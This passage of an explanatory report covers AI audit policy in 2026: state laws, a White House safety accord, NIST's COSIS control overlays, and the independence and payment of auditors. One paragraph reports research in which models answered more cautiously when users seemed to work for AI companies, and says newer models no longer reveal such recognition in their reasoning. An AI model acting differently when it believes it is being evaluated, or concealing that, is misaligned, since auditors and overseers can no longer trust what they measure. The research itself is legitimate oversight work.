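Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including cybersecurity, and to undergo an independent audit every year. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor checking that a developer followed its framework may examine the results of penetration tests, but that does not legally require the developer to carry them out.

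California and Virginia have focused first on auditors. SB 813 calls for California's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register and prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

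On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The monitoring should also ensure that models don't unintentionally hack into other systems.

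The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also described its terms as self-policing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by commissioning either a thorough investigation or a brief review.

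### NIST's control overlays

US government agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. An overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST began work on overlays for AI in 2025 under the name COSAiS. It renamed the project COSIS in October 2026 because a presidential order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* notes that the change leaves earlier documents unchanged.

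The overlays are not finished. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and planned to publish a full draft by the end of June. The project's page, as updated in October, lists no draft later than the January outline. NIST planned to complete the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

The outline lists penetration testing twice, as a general control (CA-08) and as part of a developer's own testing (SA-11(05)). NIST proposes to include both as additional controls but has not yet written guidance for either. The table of worked examples includes vulnerability scanning and threat modelling, but not penetration testing.

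Including them would still matter because the outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's "moderate" controls, which contain neither form of penetration testing. An agency that followed the overlay would therefore have a new reason to attack its classifier as well as scan the server. For now, an auditor can treat the list as a sign of NIST's thinking but can't fail a system for not complying with it.

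### Who is independent enough, and who pays

Many people in this debate earn money from audits or have another stake in them. Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Staff of AIUC and of several organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their arguments may still be right, but a rule that requires more audits, or keeps out less qualified competitors, would tend to help existing audit firms.

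In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and could publish their findings.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need to talk to staff. He argues that a million documents are no more useful than none if nobody can explain them. But he also fears that auditors who work beside the staff and join them for drinks will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, has the same worry.

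They also object to Anthropic's plan to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Some redaction seems unavoidable, since a report that explains exactly how to steal a model would help thieves. A neutral third party could partly address the objection by reading the full report and checking whether each deletion was justified.

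A model may also behave differently with embedded auditors than with ordinary customers. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised someone. Auditors should therefore run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

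Payment is a harder problem, because even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, as Brundage and colleagues say it must not, the auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Other professions often see a threat to a firm's independence when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If a firm's only clients were the six companies in the White House accord and each paid the same, each would supply about 17%. A security firm that tests hundreds of insurers and shops wouldn't have this problem.

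Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move towards paying auditors in ways that don't tie them to the companies they examine, and would require this from level 3 upwards. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, though someone would then have to supervise the fund.

The case for the existing arrangement is that companies also pay for their own financial audits, under outside supervision. The United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies after the Enron accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and require a waiting period before people move between audit firms and developers.

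Strict rules reduce the number of available auditors, which is already small. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, or nobody will be able to audit that role. Many people with the necessary skills have recently worked for an AI developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting former employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. They would also let firms form teams, so an accountancy firm could examine governance while a specialist attacks the model.

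Cost also limits capacity. Desai warns that if only the largest developers can afford an audit, much of the market will go unaudited. The insurer can probably keep its costs down by automating the nightly tests and spending its budget for outside testers on the payment agent, where a missed weakness costs the most.
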